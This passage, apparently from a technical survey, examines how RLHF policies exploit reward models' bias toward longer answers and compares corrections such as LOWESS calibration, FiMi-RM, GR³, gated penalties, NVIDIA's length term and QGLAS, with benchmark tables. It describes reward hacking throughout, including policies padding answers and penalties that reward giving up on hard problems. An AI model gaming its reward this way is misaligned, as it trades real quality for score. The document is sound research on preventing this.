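The third test comes closest to RLHF. Huang and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts with five answers each, which Meng and colleagues had already sampled from Llama 3 8B Instruct or Gemma 2 9B. A reward model scored the answers, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst answer to each prompt. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent, with the average length in characters in parentheses:

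| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Original scores | Fixed penalty | Calibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, FsfairX | 23.9 (1,967) | 41.8 (2,404) | 50.0 (1,989) | 51.4 (1,867) |
| Llama 3, GRM | 23.9 (1,967) | 41.0 (2,438) | 48.4 (1,996) | 50.5 (1,858) |
| Gemma 2, FsfairX | 47.0 (1,521) | 62.8 (2,365) | 67.5 (1,491) | 69.5 (1,798) |
| Gemma 2, GRM | 47.0 (1,521) | 63.2 (2,106) | 66.3 (1,426) | 70.5 (1,780) |

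Calibration raised the win rate by an average of 8.3 points over the original scores. The fixed penalty, a single untuned number, raised it by 5.8 points, about 70% as much. Calibration beat the penalty by 1.4 to 4.2 points. On AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, a 2-point lead in one setting would be weak evidence, but calibration led in all four.

Which correction produced shorter answers depended on the model. On Llama 3, the calibrated policies wrote the shortest answers. On Gemma 2, the fixed penalty made answers slightly shorter than before DPO. The calibrated policies wrote answers about 20% longer than the penalized ones and won more often, so the penalty may have been too strong for Gemma 2.

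In every setting, DPO lowered the average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but the length penalty and calibration both made the drop smaller. For Gemma 2 with the GRM reward model, the average fell from 63.7 to 55.3 with the original reward scores, to 57.3 with the penalty and to 58.3 with calibration. For Llama 3, the averages with the two corrections differed by at most 0.3 points.

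Huang and colleagues also trained policies with values of γ between 0 and 1. On Llama 3 with FsfairX, each increase in γ raised the win rate and shortened the answers. At γ = 0.4, the win rate was 46.4%, about halfway to the full gain. The results for Gemma 2 were less regular. With FsfairX, its answers were longest at γ = 0.4 (2,570 characters) and shortest at γ = 0.8 (1,725). A developer therefore can't rely on γ to set the length of the trained policy's answers precisely. The DPO test did not include values above 1, so it doesn't show whether the overcorrection that helped on RewardBench also helps in training.

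### Training the reward model against its own length curve

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, use a fitted curve to retrain the reward model instead of correcting its scores afterwards. Their method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train a reward model in the usual way, with its length bias.
2. Train a small network, with about 6,400 parameters, to predict the reward from the answer's length alone. The network's output r̂ should have the highest possible correlation with the reward.
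3. Continue training the reward model on the preference pairs, with an added loss equal to the absolute correlation between r and r̂. Every eight steps, training switches between the reward model and the small network.

Like LOWESS, the second stage estimates m(len), the average reward at each length. Of all functions of length, m has the highest correlation with the reward, up to rescaling. The covariance of the reward with m equals the variance of m, so it is zero only when the average reward is the same at every length. If the small network continues to approximate m as the reward model changes, driving the correlation to zero removes the whole curve, including its nonlinear part.

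The switching in the third stage matters for the same reason. If the small network were frozen, the reward model would only have to become uncorrelated with the old curve. If that curve rises steadily, a new curve that favors both very short and very long answers could be uncorrelated with the old one and still depend on length.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH conversations. The fitted reward rose almost linearly with answer length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) described the end of the curve as random variation. Few answers in this dataset are that long, so the curve's shape there is uncertain.

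The table splits accuracy on the test pairs by whether people had preferred the longer or the shorter answer. It also includes ODIN, an earlier reward model with separate outputs for length and quality:

| Reward model | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, longer preferred | Qwen, shorter preferred | Gemma, all pairs | Gemma, longer preferred | Gemma, shorter preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
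| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM narrowed the gap between the two kinds of pair from 24 points to 8 for Qwen and from 33 to 3 for Gemma. Overall accuracy fell slightly for Qwen and rose slightly for Gemma. People preferred the longer answer in 58% of these pairs, so a reward model biased toward length has an advantage on this test, unlike on RewardBench. The lack of a consistent gain in accuracy here supports the suspicion that part of the gain on RewardBench came from the test set.

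Lower accuracy doesn't have to mean a worse training signal. Zhao and colleagues argue that an ordinary reward model gets easy points from the length shortcut. They compared the policies' answers with those of the SFT model on AlpacaEval. The table gives length-controlled win rates in percent, with lengths in tokens in parentheses:

| Use of the reward model | Ordinary | Length penalty | ODIN | FiMi-RM |
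|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, Qwen | 68.3 (148) | 69.2 (144) | 71.4 (115) | 72.6 (125) |
| Best-of-8, Gemma | 62.9 (179) | 62.7 (158) | 63.5 (168) | 66.7 (123) |
| DPO, Qwen | 58.6 (254) | 57.7 (227) | 58.9 (244) | 62.2 (174) |
| DPO, Gemma | 57.4 (267) | 57.8 (250) | 58.0 (214) | 59.5 (189) |

In the DPO runs, the reward models only relabeled which answer was the winner in 8,000 recorded pairs. FiMi-RM did best in all four comparisons, beating the next best by 1.2 to 3.3 points. In a best-of-8 test with reward models trained on a broader preference dataset, it also raised the win rate from 62.0% to 66.6%, although answers became only 2% shorter.

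The evidence that the curve must be nonlinear is weaker. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, Qwen's best-of-8 win rate fell from 72.6% to 71.7%, a difference well within the noise for a test of this size. A polynomial scored 67.1%, worse than the ordinary reward model, so a flexible curve that fits badly can lower the win rate.

Zhao and colleagues did not include post-hoc calibration in their comparisons, so it is unclear whether retraining the reward model gives better results than fitting a LOWESS curve to the ordinary model's scores.

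### When the policy moves beyond the fitted lengths

A curve fitted before RL describes the answers that the policy wrote at that time. In the running example, the LOWESS curve reaches 1.05 at 400 tokens, where the scored answers end. Suppose that the policy then starts to write answers of 600 tokens. The calibration code needs a value for the curve at that length, and it could keep the last value or continue the last slope of 0.0015 per token. A typical answer should end up with a calibrated reward of zero:

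| How the code extends the curve | Value at 600 tokens | Calibrated reward if typical answers score 1.35 | Calibrated reward if typical answers score 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the last value | 1.05 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Continues the last slope | 1.35 | 0 | −0.30 |

Which rule is right depends on whether the length bias keeps growing past 400 tokens. If it does, keeping the last value lets the policy raise its reward by writing longer answers of ordinary quality. If the bias levels off, as it did in FiMi-RM's data, continuing the slope penalizes long answers even when they are better. The original four answers had calibrated rewards between −0.05 and 0.10, so an error of 0.30 would dominate the update.

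The curve can also go out of date at lengths it does cover. Suppose the policy learns to end its 300-token answers with a summary that the reward model overrates, and their average reward rises from 0.90 to 1.10. The old curve still subtracts 0.90, so every such answer gets an extra 0.20. A 100-token answer has no room for the summary, so it doesn't get the extra reward.

The remedy is to refit the curve every few training steps, using the answers from recent batches, and subtract the new curve from later rewards. Refitting takes little compute, and a GRPO batch of 64 prompts with eight answers each has 512 answers, about as many as the few hundred that were enough on RewardBench.

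With only 64 prompts, though, the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores could badly distort the curve. Subtracting each group's average from both the rewards and the lengths before fitting removes these constants. The fit then describes how reward varies with length relative to the group, which is what GRPO needs, but it no longer distinguishes a group of short answers from a group of long ones.

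Frequent refitting also causes problems. A curve fitted to a small batch is noisy, so the reward for the same answer would change from one update to the next. In PPO, the value function then has to relearn its predictions after each change. As with any refit during training, the new curve may also subtract real improvements that came with greater length. One way to limit these problems is to check the correlation between calibrated reward and length within each batch's groups, and refit only when it moves clearly away from zero.

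### Evidence from online runs

Zhao and colleagues tested FiMi-RM in one online setting, using GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B with eight answers per prompt. With the ordinary reward model, the policy had a length-controlled win rate of 58.8% and wrote 1,285 characters on average. With FiMi-RM, the win rate rose to 67.4% and the average length fell to 999 characters. The 8.6-point gain is more than twice the gain in the DPO test on the same base model. Removing length bias may matter more in online training because the policy has more opportunity to exploit it.

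The paper doesn't mention updating the reward model or its length curve during this run, so the result suggests that a correction made before RL can keep working for at least one training run. But this run may not have been a hard test, because the answers stayed fairly short, at about 250 tokens on average. Many were probably within the range of lengths the reward model was trained on.

Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, combined a length correction with an estimate of each prompt's constant. Their concern was that reward models learn to favor a format, such as a technical article, whatever format the prompt asks for. They added an output to the reward model that reads only the prompt and predicts the average reward of its answers, C(x). Subtracting C(x) leaves the optimal policy unchanged but allows a better estimate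 of the length effect. If C(x) is accurate,

covariance of r(x, y) − C(x) with len(y) = average over prompts of the covariance of reward and length within each prompt

The combined method, LPBC, trains a quality output to be uncorrelated with length after this subtraction. This avoids the error that differences between prompts cause in a pooled curve.

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b with PPO against several reward models. The table gives scores on MT-Bench and accuracy on MMLU (academic knowledge) and DROP (reading comprehension):

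| Reward model | MT-Bench | MMLU | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.09 | 43.8% | 29.5% |
| ODIN | 3.12 | 42.3% | 29.8% |
| Prompt correction alone | 2.98 | 43.8% | 31.6% |
| ODIN with the prompt correction | 3.21 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| LPBC | 3.67 | 45.9% | 31.6% |

The two corrections together did better than either alone on MT-Bench and MMLU. None of these scores measures answer length, so they don't show how much of the length bias the policy still exploited. The reward models were also weak. On the safety pairs of a reward-model benchmark, every version was right less than 35% of the time, well below chance. The base model dates from 2023, and the results may not carry over to stronger models.

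As in the FiMi-RM run, the correction came from the reward model's training, and the paper does not describe refitting it while the policy trained. Measuring the benefit of refitting would require two RL runs with the same reward model, one with a fixed curve and one with the curve refitted to recent answers.

The closest evidence comes from the training of FiMi-RM, where the reward model changes instead of the policy. When Zhao and colleagues stopped updating the small network in the third stage, the best-of-8 win rate fell from 72.6% to 71.2%, and the average answer grew from 543 to 588 characters. An outdated curve would shift both numbers in these directions, but the drop in win rate is small enough to be noise.

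## Can the penalty depend on how good the answer is?

A linear length penalty subtracts the same amount per token from good and bad answers, so a policy can raise its reward just by making bad answers shorter. When answers are either right or wrong, developers can avoid this by penalizing length only in correct answers. Reward models give continuous scores, so RLHF needs another method, such as multiplying the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* introduces such a factor, called Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³). Its developers report that GR³ produced answers about half as long as those from ordinary GRPO and just as good, but an independent test found a clear loss of quality.

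### Adding a length term or multiplying by one

An additive correction gives the reward R + λS, where S is a score that falls as the answer grows and λ is its weight. With R̄ and S̄ for the group means, the GRPO advantage is

[(R − R̄) + λ(S − S̄)] / √(var R + λ² var S + 2λ cov(R, S))

The length term has the same weight λ for every answer, whatever its reward. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the terms with R cancel and only length affects the update, even if all of the answers are worthless. The earlier example of four equal rewards is one such case.

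A multiplicative correction gives the reward R · S. Writing S as S̄ + (S − S̄) and subtracting the group mean of RS gives

RS − mean(RS) = R(S − S̄) + S̄(R − R̄) − cov(R, S)

Here the answer's own reward scales the length term, so an answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being shorter. GR³ uses the factor

S = 1 / (1 + κ · len / mean length in the group)

The paper writes α for κ. The table applies both corrections to answers of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, with a penalty of 0.0025 per token or κ = 0.33:

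| Rewards, shortest answer first | GRPO advantages with the penalty | GRPO advantages with the GR³ factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | −0.45, −1.34, 1.34, 0.45 | −1.00, −1.00, 1.09, 0.91 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.43, 0.35, −0.53, −1.25 |

When all four answers are wrong, the penalty still trains the policy to write shorter ones, but the factor has no effect. In the mixed group, the penalty discourages the longer wrong answer three times as much as the shorter one, while the factor discourages both equally.

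When all the rewards in a group are equal and positive, the update depends only on length under both methods. Four poor answers that each score 0.05 would have the same GR³ advantages as four answers with the same lengths that each score 0.8, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the common reward. According to the paper, length control is weak when rewards are low and strengthens as they rise. This is true among answers in a group with mixed rewards, but not always between groups.

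In the developers' experiments, additive penalties of several strengths quickly shortened answers and lowered the task reward, while the multiplicative version kept improving it. They conclude that additive penalties fail for any λ. This is too broad, because the adaptive penalty in *LACONIC* is also additive, and with a budget of 2,000 tokens it gave slightly higher accuracy than GRPO without a penalty.

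### Penalizing only correct answers

Gating means applying the length penalty only to successful answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the simplest form:

reward = 1 − γ · len if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

As in *LACONIC*, the coefficient must be small enough to keep long correct answers above wrong ones.

The reasoning model Kimi k1.5 used a partial gate. For a correct answer, it added

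b = 0.5 − (len − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are lengths within the group. For a wrong answer, it added b or 0, whichever was smaller. With lengths of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, correct answers get 0.50, 0.17, −0.17 and −0.50, while wrong answers get 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.50. A wrong answer can't earn a bonus for brevity, but a long one still loses reward, so length drives the update when every answer is wrong. The GR³ developers tried this rule and report that training collapsed.

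Even a full gate can train the policy away from correct answers. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a reward of 1 for correct answers up to the median length of the correct ones, 0.5 for longer correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. If a share p of the group is correct, and half of those answers are short, the mean reward is 0.75p. The reward for a longer correct answer falls below this mean, giving it a negative advantage, when p exceeds two thirds. In a group of 16, that requires at least 11 correct answers.

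GR³ has the same problem. If most answers in a group have the top reward, some of the longer ones must fall below the group's mean, no matter how small κ is. Nohara and colleagues describe a method called DRPO that avoids this. It gives shorter correct answers more weight but normalizes the weights among correct answers only, so every correct answer keeps a positive training signal.

*Think Dense, Not Long* names "dilution of the length baseline" as another fault of adding a length penalty to a correctness reward. Wrong answers receive no penalty, so they lower the group's average penalty. Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct and average 400 tokens. At γ per token, the group's average penalty is 100γ, so a correct answer of 400 tokens is penalized 300γ more than average even though its length is typical. On an easy prompt where every answer is correct, an answer of typical length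 would be penalized no more than average.

The size of the penalty also depends on the unit used to measure length. Arora and Zanette's gated penalty counts how many standard deviations an answer is above the group's mean length, then passes that number through the logistic function. On an easy prompt, where lengths may have a standard deviation of only 5 tokens, going from the mean length to 10 tokens above it raises the penalty from 0.50λ to 0.88λ. On a hard prompt with a standard deviation of 2,000 tokens, the same 10 tokens barely change the penalty.

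In the GR³ experiments, this penalty shortened easy answers far too much and hard ones too little. After 800 steps with λ = 0.2, accuracy on MATH500 was 60.5%, compared with 87.2% for ordinary GRPO. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy about matched GRPO's, and answers still averaged 10,412 tokens. GR³ scored 88.7% on MATH500. It divides by the mean length, which doesn't approach zero when a policy's answers become similar in length. *PACE* (2026) also reports that training accuracy collapsed after about 150 steps with a penalty that standardizes length as Arora and Zanette's does.

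### Why gating doesn't carry over to reward models

If rewards are only 0 or 1, gating and multiplying give the same result. A wrong answer gets zero either way, and multiplying a correct answer's reward by S equals subtracting a penalty of 1 − S.

A learned reward has no value that marks success, so gating would need a threshold. Suppose the running example's rewards range from 0 to 1, and rewards above 0.90 are multiplied by the GR³ factor with κ = 0.33. C falls from 0.95 to 0.68 and D from 1.00 to 0.65, while B stays at 0.80 and now has the highest reward. If an answer of average length improved from 0.89 to 0.91, its reward would drop to 0.68.

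The GR³ paper tests gates with several thresholds in RLHF. All of them produced a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO and shorter answers than the starting model.

Applying the factor to every answer avoids the jump at the threshold. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, uses a multiplicative gate for continuous scores of this kind. The gate reduces the credit for content when the output is much longer or shorter than the reference text. The developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the output is too long. They don't do this when it is too short, because subtracting a penalty there could make an empty output score higher than half a page of correct text.

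### GR³ in the running example

With κ = 0.33, GR³ makes C the winner:

| Answer | Length (tokens) | Reward | Factor | GR³ reward | GRPO advantage before | GRPO advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.44 | −1.60 | −1.70 |
| B | 200 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63 | −0.06 | 0.32 |
| C | 300 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| D | 400 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.55 |

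D would win with κ below 0.16, B with κ between 0.75 and 3.75, and A with κ above 3.75. When κ is very large, the factor is almost proportional to 1 / len, so GR³ in effect divides the reward by length.

To choose κ, the developers imagine an answer with the group's highest reward and average length, and require its advantage not to be negative:

highest reward / (1 + κ) ≥ mean GR³ reward in the group

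At κ = 0.33, the left side is 0.75 and the right side is 0.60, so the running example passes. The developers test several values of κ in a short calibration phase at the start of training and choose the largest one at which at least 99.9% of groups pass. For math and programming, this gave 0.33. In a sweep on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, κ = 1 made answers much shorter but lost much of the accuracy gain, while 0.2 and 0.1 mostly made answers longer.

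The check protects a hypothetical answer of average length, not the best answer the policy wrote. The running example passes at any κ. At κ = 1, it passes by 0.50 to 0.40, but D scores only 0.38 and has a negative advantage.

The check also fails whenever all the answers have the highest reward but different lengths, because the factor is a convex function of length and so its average over the group is greater than its value at the average length. The developers exclude such groups from training.

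### Making the reward non-negative

Multiplying by the GR³ factor favors longer answers when rewards are negative, as dividing by length does, so it requires rewards of zero or more. At κ = 0.33, a reward of −1 becomes −0.88 for the 100-token answer and −0.65 for the 400-token one.

For RLHF, the GR³ developers therefore compare each answer's raw score with that of a reference answer to the same prompt:

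R(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

The logistic function σ keeps R between 0 and 1, and subtracting the reference answer's reward cancels the prompt's arbitrary constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model, R is the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference, so a value near zero means the answer would almost never be preferred.

The winning answer still depends on the reference. If we treat the running example's rewards as raw scores and keep κ at 0.33, B wins against a reference that scores 0.80. Against a very weak reference that scores −2, all four answers are almost certain to be preferred, so R hardly differs between them and the shortest answer, A, wins. Against a very strong reference that scores 4, C wins.

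### Results in RLHF

The developers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, without their reasoning mode, on prompts from Chatbot Arena. A Skywork reward model scored the answers. The table gives scores on Arena-Hard, which did not correct for length, and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with average lengths in tokens in parentheses:

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
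| Qwen3-4B | None | 66.6 (1,139) | 40.1 (737) |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 85.8 (2,374) | 33.9 (1,993) |
| Qwen3-4B | GR³ | 85.9 (1,377) | 44.1 (859) |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 77.2 (1,171) | 50.2 (778) |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 90.6 (2,343) | 53.5 (1,670) |
| Qwen3-8B | GR³ | 92.8 (1,178) | 55.8 (765) |

GR³ matched or beat GRPO on Arena-Hard with answers 42% to 50% shorter. Dong and colleagues suspected that the judge favored longer answers, which would have put GR³ at a disadvantage. On Qwen3-4B, training with ordinary GRPO lowered the length-controlled win rate, while training with GR³ raised it.

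The developers tested their own method and did not compare it with a tuned linear penalty or post-hoc calibration. The results are therefore stronger evidence for controlling length in general than for doing so by multiplication.

The coefficient that the paper lists for the chat runs, κ = 0.00133, is also surprisingly small, about 250 times smaller than for math. In the running example, it would lower D's reward by only 0.002 and leave D the clear winner. Such a small κ could still matter when answers are far better than the reference. Suppose a 500-token answer leads the reference by 7 points and a 1,500-token answer leads it by 8. Their values of R are 0.9991 and 0.9997, so in a group averaging 1,000 tokens, even κ = 0.00133 gives the shorter answer the higher reward. If the first answer only matched the reference and the second led it by 1 point, R would be 0.50 and 0.73, and length would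 hardly matter.

This might explain why answers under GR³ first grew and later shrank during training. The developers interpret this as the policy first improving its answers and then cutting excess length.

### NVIDIA's group-relative length control

The group-relative length term in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano*, described earlier, is added to reward-model scores between 1 and 5. For each of the 16 responses to a prompt, it starts from

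w = 1 − (len − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

which is 1 for the shortest response in the group and 0 for the longest. The training code subtracts the group's average w, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the reward, once for the reasoning and once for the final answer. The response with the shortest reasoning gets another 0.5 if its original reward is at or above the group's 80th percentile, and the same rule applies to the shortest final answer.

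Only the bonus depends on quality. The length term gives a short response up to 0.5 points more than a longer one for each part, even if the short response is the worst in the group. It also magnifies small differences in length. If the 16 final answers range from 200 to 210 tokens, the longest still scores 0.5 less than the shortest, before any bonus.

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applies the same length term and bonus in its RLHF stage, where the policy always reasons before it answers.

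A later NVIDIA model uses the opposite gate. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes a run that penalized long responses only if their reward was at or below the group's mean. The penalty began at 32,768 tokens and rose to 0.25 over the next 16,384. This discourages long failures without reducing the reward of above-average long responses. Late in the run, the developers also added a small group-relative length term.

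### An independent test, and keeping length out of the reward

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, tested GR³ and NVIDIA's method against their own, called QGLAS. They trained Qwen3-4B and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts, with a Skywork reward model and the logistic transformation. Their measure of quality is the average score on three benchmarks covering instruction following, difficult user requests and creative writing. The table compares each method with RL that had no length control:

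| Method | Qwen3-4B, share of quality gain kept | Qwen3-4B, reduction in length | GLM-4.7-Flash, share of quality gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash, reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR³, κ = 0.3 | 75.5% | 32.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% |
| NVIDIA's method | 74.9% | 31.6% | 68.3% | 31.5% |
| QGLAS | 102.0% | 32.4% | 98.4% | 31.9% |

A weaker GR³ factor preserved more of the gain but shortened responses less. On Qwen3-4B, κ = 0.1 kept 94.1% of the gain and shortened responses by 17.3%, while κ = 0.6 kept 45.4% and shortened them by 49.1%. These values all passed the GR³ developers' check in at least 99.9% of groups, so a κ that passes can still lose more than half of the gain.

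The test doesn't directly contradict the original results. Weng and colleagues' smallest κ was 75 times the 0.00133 listed for the GR³ chat runs, their policies reasoned before answering, and their training did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Without that division, a κ of 0.00133 would probably have had almost no effect.

The results also differ between tasks, which the averages don't show. About 91% of Qwen3-4B's quality gain came from creative writing. GR³ kept 91% of the improvement on those tasks, and NVIDIA's method kept 82%. On difficult requests, GR³ kept only 27% of the improvement, while NVIDIA's method kept 83%.

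Weng and colleagues attribute part of the loss to reversed advantages. Changing one answer's reward shifts the group's mean and so changes every other answer's advantage. An answer that was slightly better than average can get a negative advantage even if its own reward is unchanged. When they applied GR³ with κ = 0.3 to stored responses, it reversed 5.1% of advantages with a learned reward model, but only 0.1% after they converted the same scores to 0 or 1. With two kinds of language-model judge, it reversed 18.6% and 11.5%.

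To test whether these reversals matter, they retrained Qwen3-4B with GR³ and set every reversed advantage to zero. The model then kept 86.8% of the quality gain, up from 75.5%, with about the same reduction in length. Reversals therefore seem to explain some, but not all, of the lost quality.

QGLAS prevents them by computing advantages from the original rewards and only then adding a length bonus. An answer gets the bonus if its advantage is positive and it is shorter than the average answer with a positive advantage. The bonus is larger when the rewards of the positive-advantage answers are close together relative to the spread of rewards in the whole group.

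In the running example, only C and D have positive advantages, and they average 350 tokens. With Weng and colleagues' main settings, C gets a bonus of 0.22, which raises its advantage from 0.71 to 0.93, still slightly below D's 0.96. The other three advantages don't change. Replacing the adaptive bonus strength with a constant reduced the retained share of the quality gain from 102% to 82%, although no advantage changed sign.

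QGLAS led GR³ by 2.0 to 4.1 points in average score in each of three runs on Qwen3-4B, so chance probably doesn't explain the lead on that model, but each method had only one run on GLM-4.7-Flash. With the two language-model judges as the reward, QGLAS still kept 99.4% of the quality gain while shortening responses by 28% to 29%. Weng and colleagues tested their own method in these runs, as the GR³ developers did in theirs.

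## When do length corrections make answers too short?

A length correction makes answers too short when it subtracts more reward per token than the length bias added. This can happen because the bias levels off in long answers, because some prompts need longer answers than others, or because the reward model already scores short ones higher. Models give false answers to misleading questions more often when told to be brief, and strong length penalties in RL can lower accuracy on hard problems.

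### When the bias levels off

The following example is an illustration and does not describe any measured reward model. Suppose that all answers are equally good and that the reward model adds a bias of

b(len) = 1 − exp(−len / 100)

The bias reaches 0.63 at 100 tokens and 0.86 at 200, then levels off just below 1. With a linear penalty, the reward is b(len) − α · len. It peaks at the length where one more token adds exactly α to the bias:

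exp(−len / 100) / 100 = α, so len = −100 · ln(100α)

| α per token | Length with the highest reward | Bias at that length | Penalty at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 230 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 0.0025 | 139 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| 0.005 | 69 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each doubling of α shortens the highest-scoring length by another 69 tokens, until it reaches zero. At α = 0.01, the penalty cancels even the bias from the first token, so an empty answer scores highest. In real training, differences in quality and the KL penalty would usually prevent empty answers, but the reward would still push answers of equal quality toward zero length.

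The penalty can also make a better answer lose because it is longer. At α = 0.0025, a 400-token answer gains 0.23 more reward from length bias than a 139-token answer but loses 0.65 more to the penalty, so it needs a quality advantage of more than 0.42 to win. Under Bradley–Terry, people judging quality alone would have to prefer the longer answer more than 60% of the time.

Fitting α to the bias doesn't solve the problem when the bias levels off with length. A straight line then corrects too little for short answers and too much for long ones, as in the calibration example. Such a bias is plausible, since the curves that Zhao and colleagues fitted flattened after about 100 tokens.

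### One correction for different prompts and reward models

A calibration curve that follows the average reward exactly can still overcorrect on individual prompts. Suppose 200 extra tokens add 0.6 to the quality of a tutorial and nothing to that of a trivia answer, and length bias adds 0.2 to both rewards. The reward rises by 0.8 for the tutorial and 0.2 for the trivia answer. Calibration on an equal mix subtracts the average, 0.5. The longer tutorial then scores only 0.3 above the shorter one, half the difference in quality, and the longer trivia answer scores 0.3 below the shorter one although it is no worse.

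A length penalty does more harm when the reward model already favors short answers. For example, scores from Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness reward model had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. The model matched only 68% of held-out labels, and under PPO the answers eventually looked strange.

If the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, the answer lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and the two have a correlation of −0.3, the reward falls by an average of 0.006 for each extra token. A length penalty of 0.004 per token would increase that drop to 0.010. Calibration would instead raise the scores of long answers relative to short ones, because it subtracts a curve that falls with length. That could also be a mistake, since a brief refusal is often the best response to a harmful request. A developer who combines helpfulness and harmlessness rewards should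 therefore measure the length effect in each before correcting either.

### Should a correction remove the whole length effect?

The argument for removing a reward model's length preference entirely is that a policy will exploit whatever remains, because adding words is easier than improving an answer. A reward model with this flaw can still score well on preference data, because preferring longer answers raises its accuracy there.

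The DPO results of Zhao and colleagues support removal. The table compares policies trained with an ordinary reward model to policies trained with FiMi-RM, which Zhao and colleagues trained to have no correlation with its own length curve. The win rates are against the SFT model and do not correct for length. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Measure | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, FiMi-RM | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, FiMi-RM |
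|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 254 | 174 | 267 | 189 |
| Win rate | 61.7% | 67.3% | 59.8% | 61.6% |
| MT-Bench score | 4.44 | 4.82 | 3.53 | 3.99 |
| IFEval accuracy | 17.4% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.6% |

GPT-4, the judge, tends to favor longer answers, yet it preferred the shorter ones more often. A good long answer can also still win after the correction removes the average effect of length. If the reward model gives a higher score for a needed caveat, an answer that includes it can outscore others of the same length.

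Longer answers are sometimes better on average, and a correction that removes the entire effect of length on reward then removes credit for quality along with the bias. Zhao and colleagues themselves question whether the correlation between length and human preference is zero. They note that for summaries and open-ended questions, people often rate thorough explanations with evidence above brief, vague ones, and that some users explicitly ask for detail.

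The argument for full removal is probably strongest in long RL runs, where the policy has many chances to exploit any remaining bias. It is weaker for best-of-n with a small n, which can only choose among answers the policy already writes.

### The factual cost of asking for brevity

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025), a safety benchmark from the testing company Giskard, measured the effect of asking for a short answer in the prompt. It tested 17 non-reasoning models on questions drawn from satirical articles and ironic forum posts in English, French and Spanish. One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins an election. A model failed if a majority of three language models judged that it had presented the invented story as fact.

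Each model gave about 446 answers under instructions such as "answer the question in a few words" and about 430 under neutral prompts. Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with the concise instructions, after a correction for testing many models. The largest drop was 20%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large were among the eleven, while GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B showed no significant difference.

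Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, attributes the drop to short answers leaving too little room to rebut a false premise, which usually takes more words than accepting it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the scoring rules also accepted a statement that the model knew of no such event, which fits in a few words. An instruction to answer briefly may also lead the model to assume that a short factual answer exists.

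The differences between models may partly reflect how strictly they follow an instruction to be brief. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the same instruction shortened the median response of large models by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but the responses of small models by only 15%.

These experiments changed the prompt rather than the training, so they don't measure the effect of a length penalty. During RL, a policy can learn which details to keep if omitting a correction lowers the reward. It wouldn't learn to keep the correction this way if the reward model failed to detect the factual error.

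*Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) found little or no improvement in hallucination resistance from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Reasoning models were better at debunking claims that a user stated explicitly, but no better at handling subtle false premises. The update does not report a new comparison of concise and neutral prompts, so how brevity affects hallucination in these models is unknown.

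### Accuracy on hard problems

A linear length penalty can reward a policy for giving up on a hard problem. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and each token subtracts 0.0001. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens raises the chance of success from 90% to 92% on an easy problem and from 5% to 35% on a hard one. The extra tokens subtract 0.4 on either problem, so short answers get a higher expected reward on both, even though accuracy on the hard one is 30 percentage points lower.

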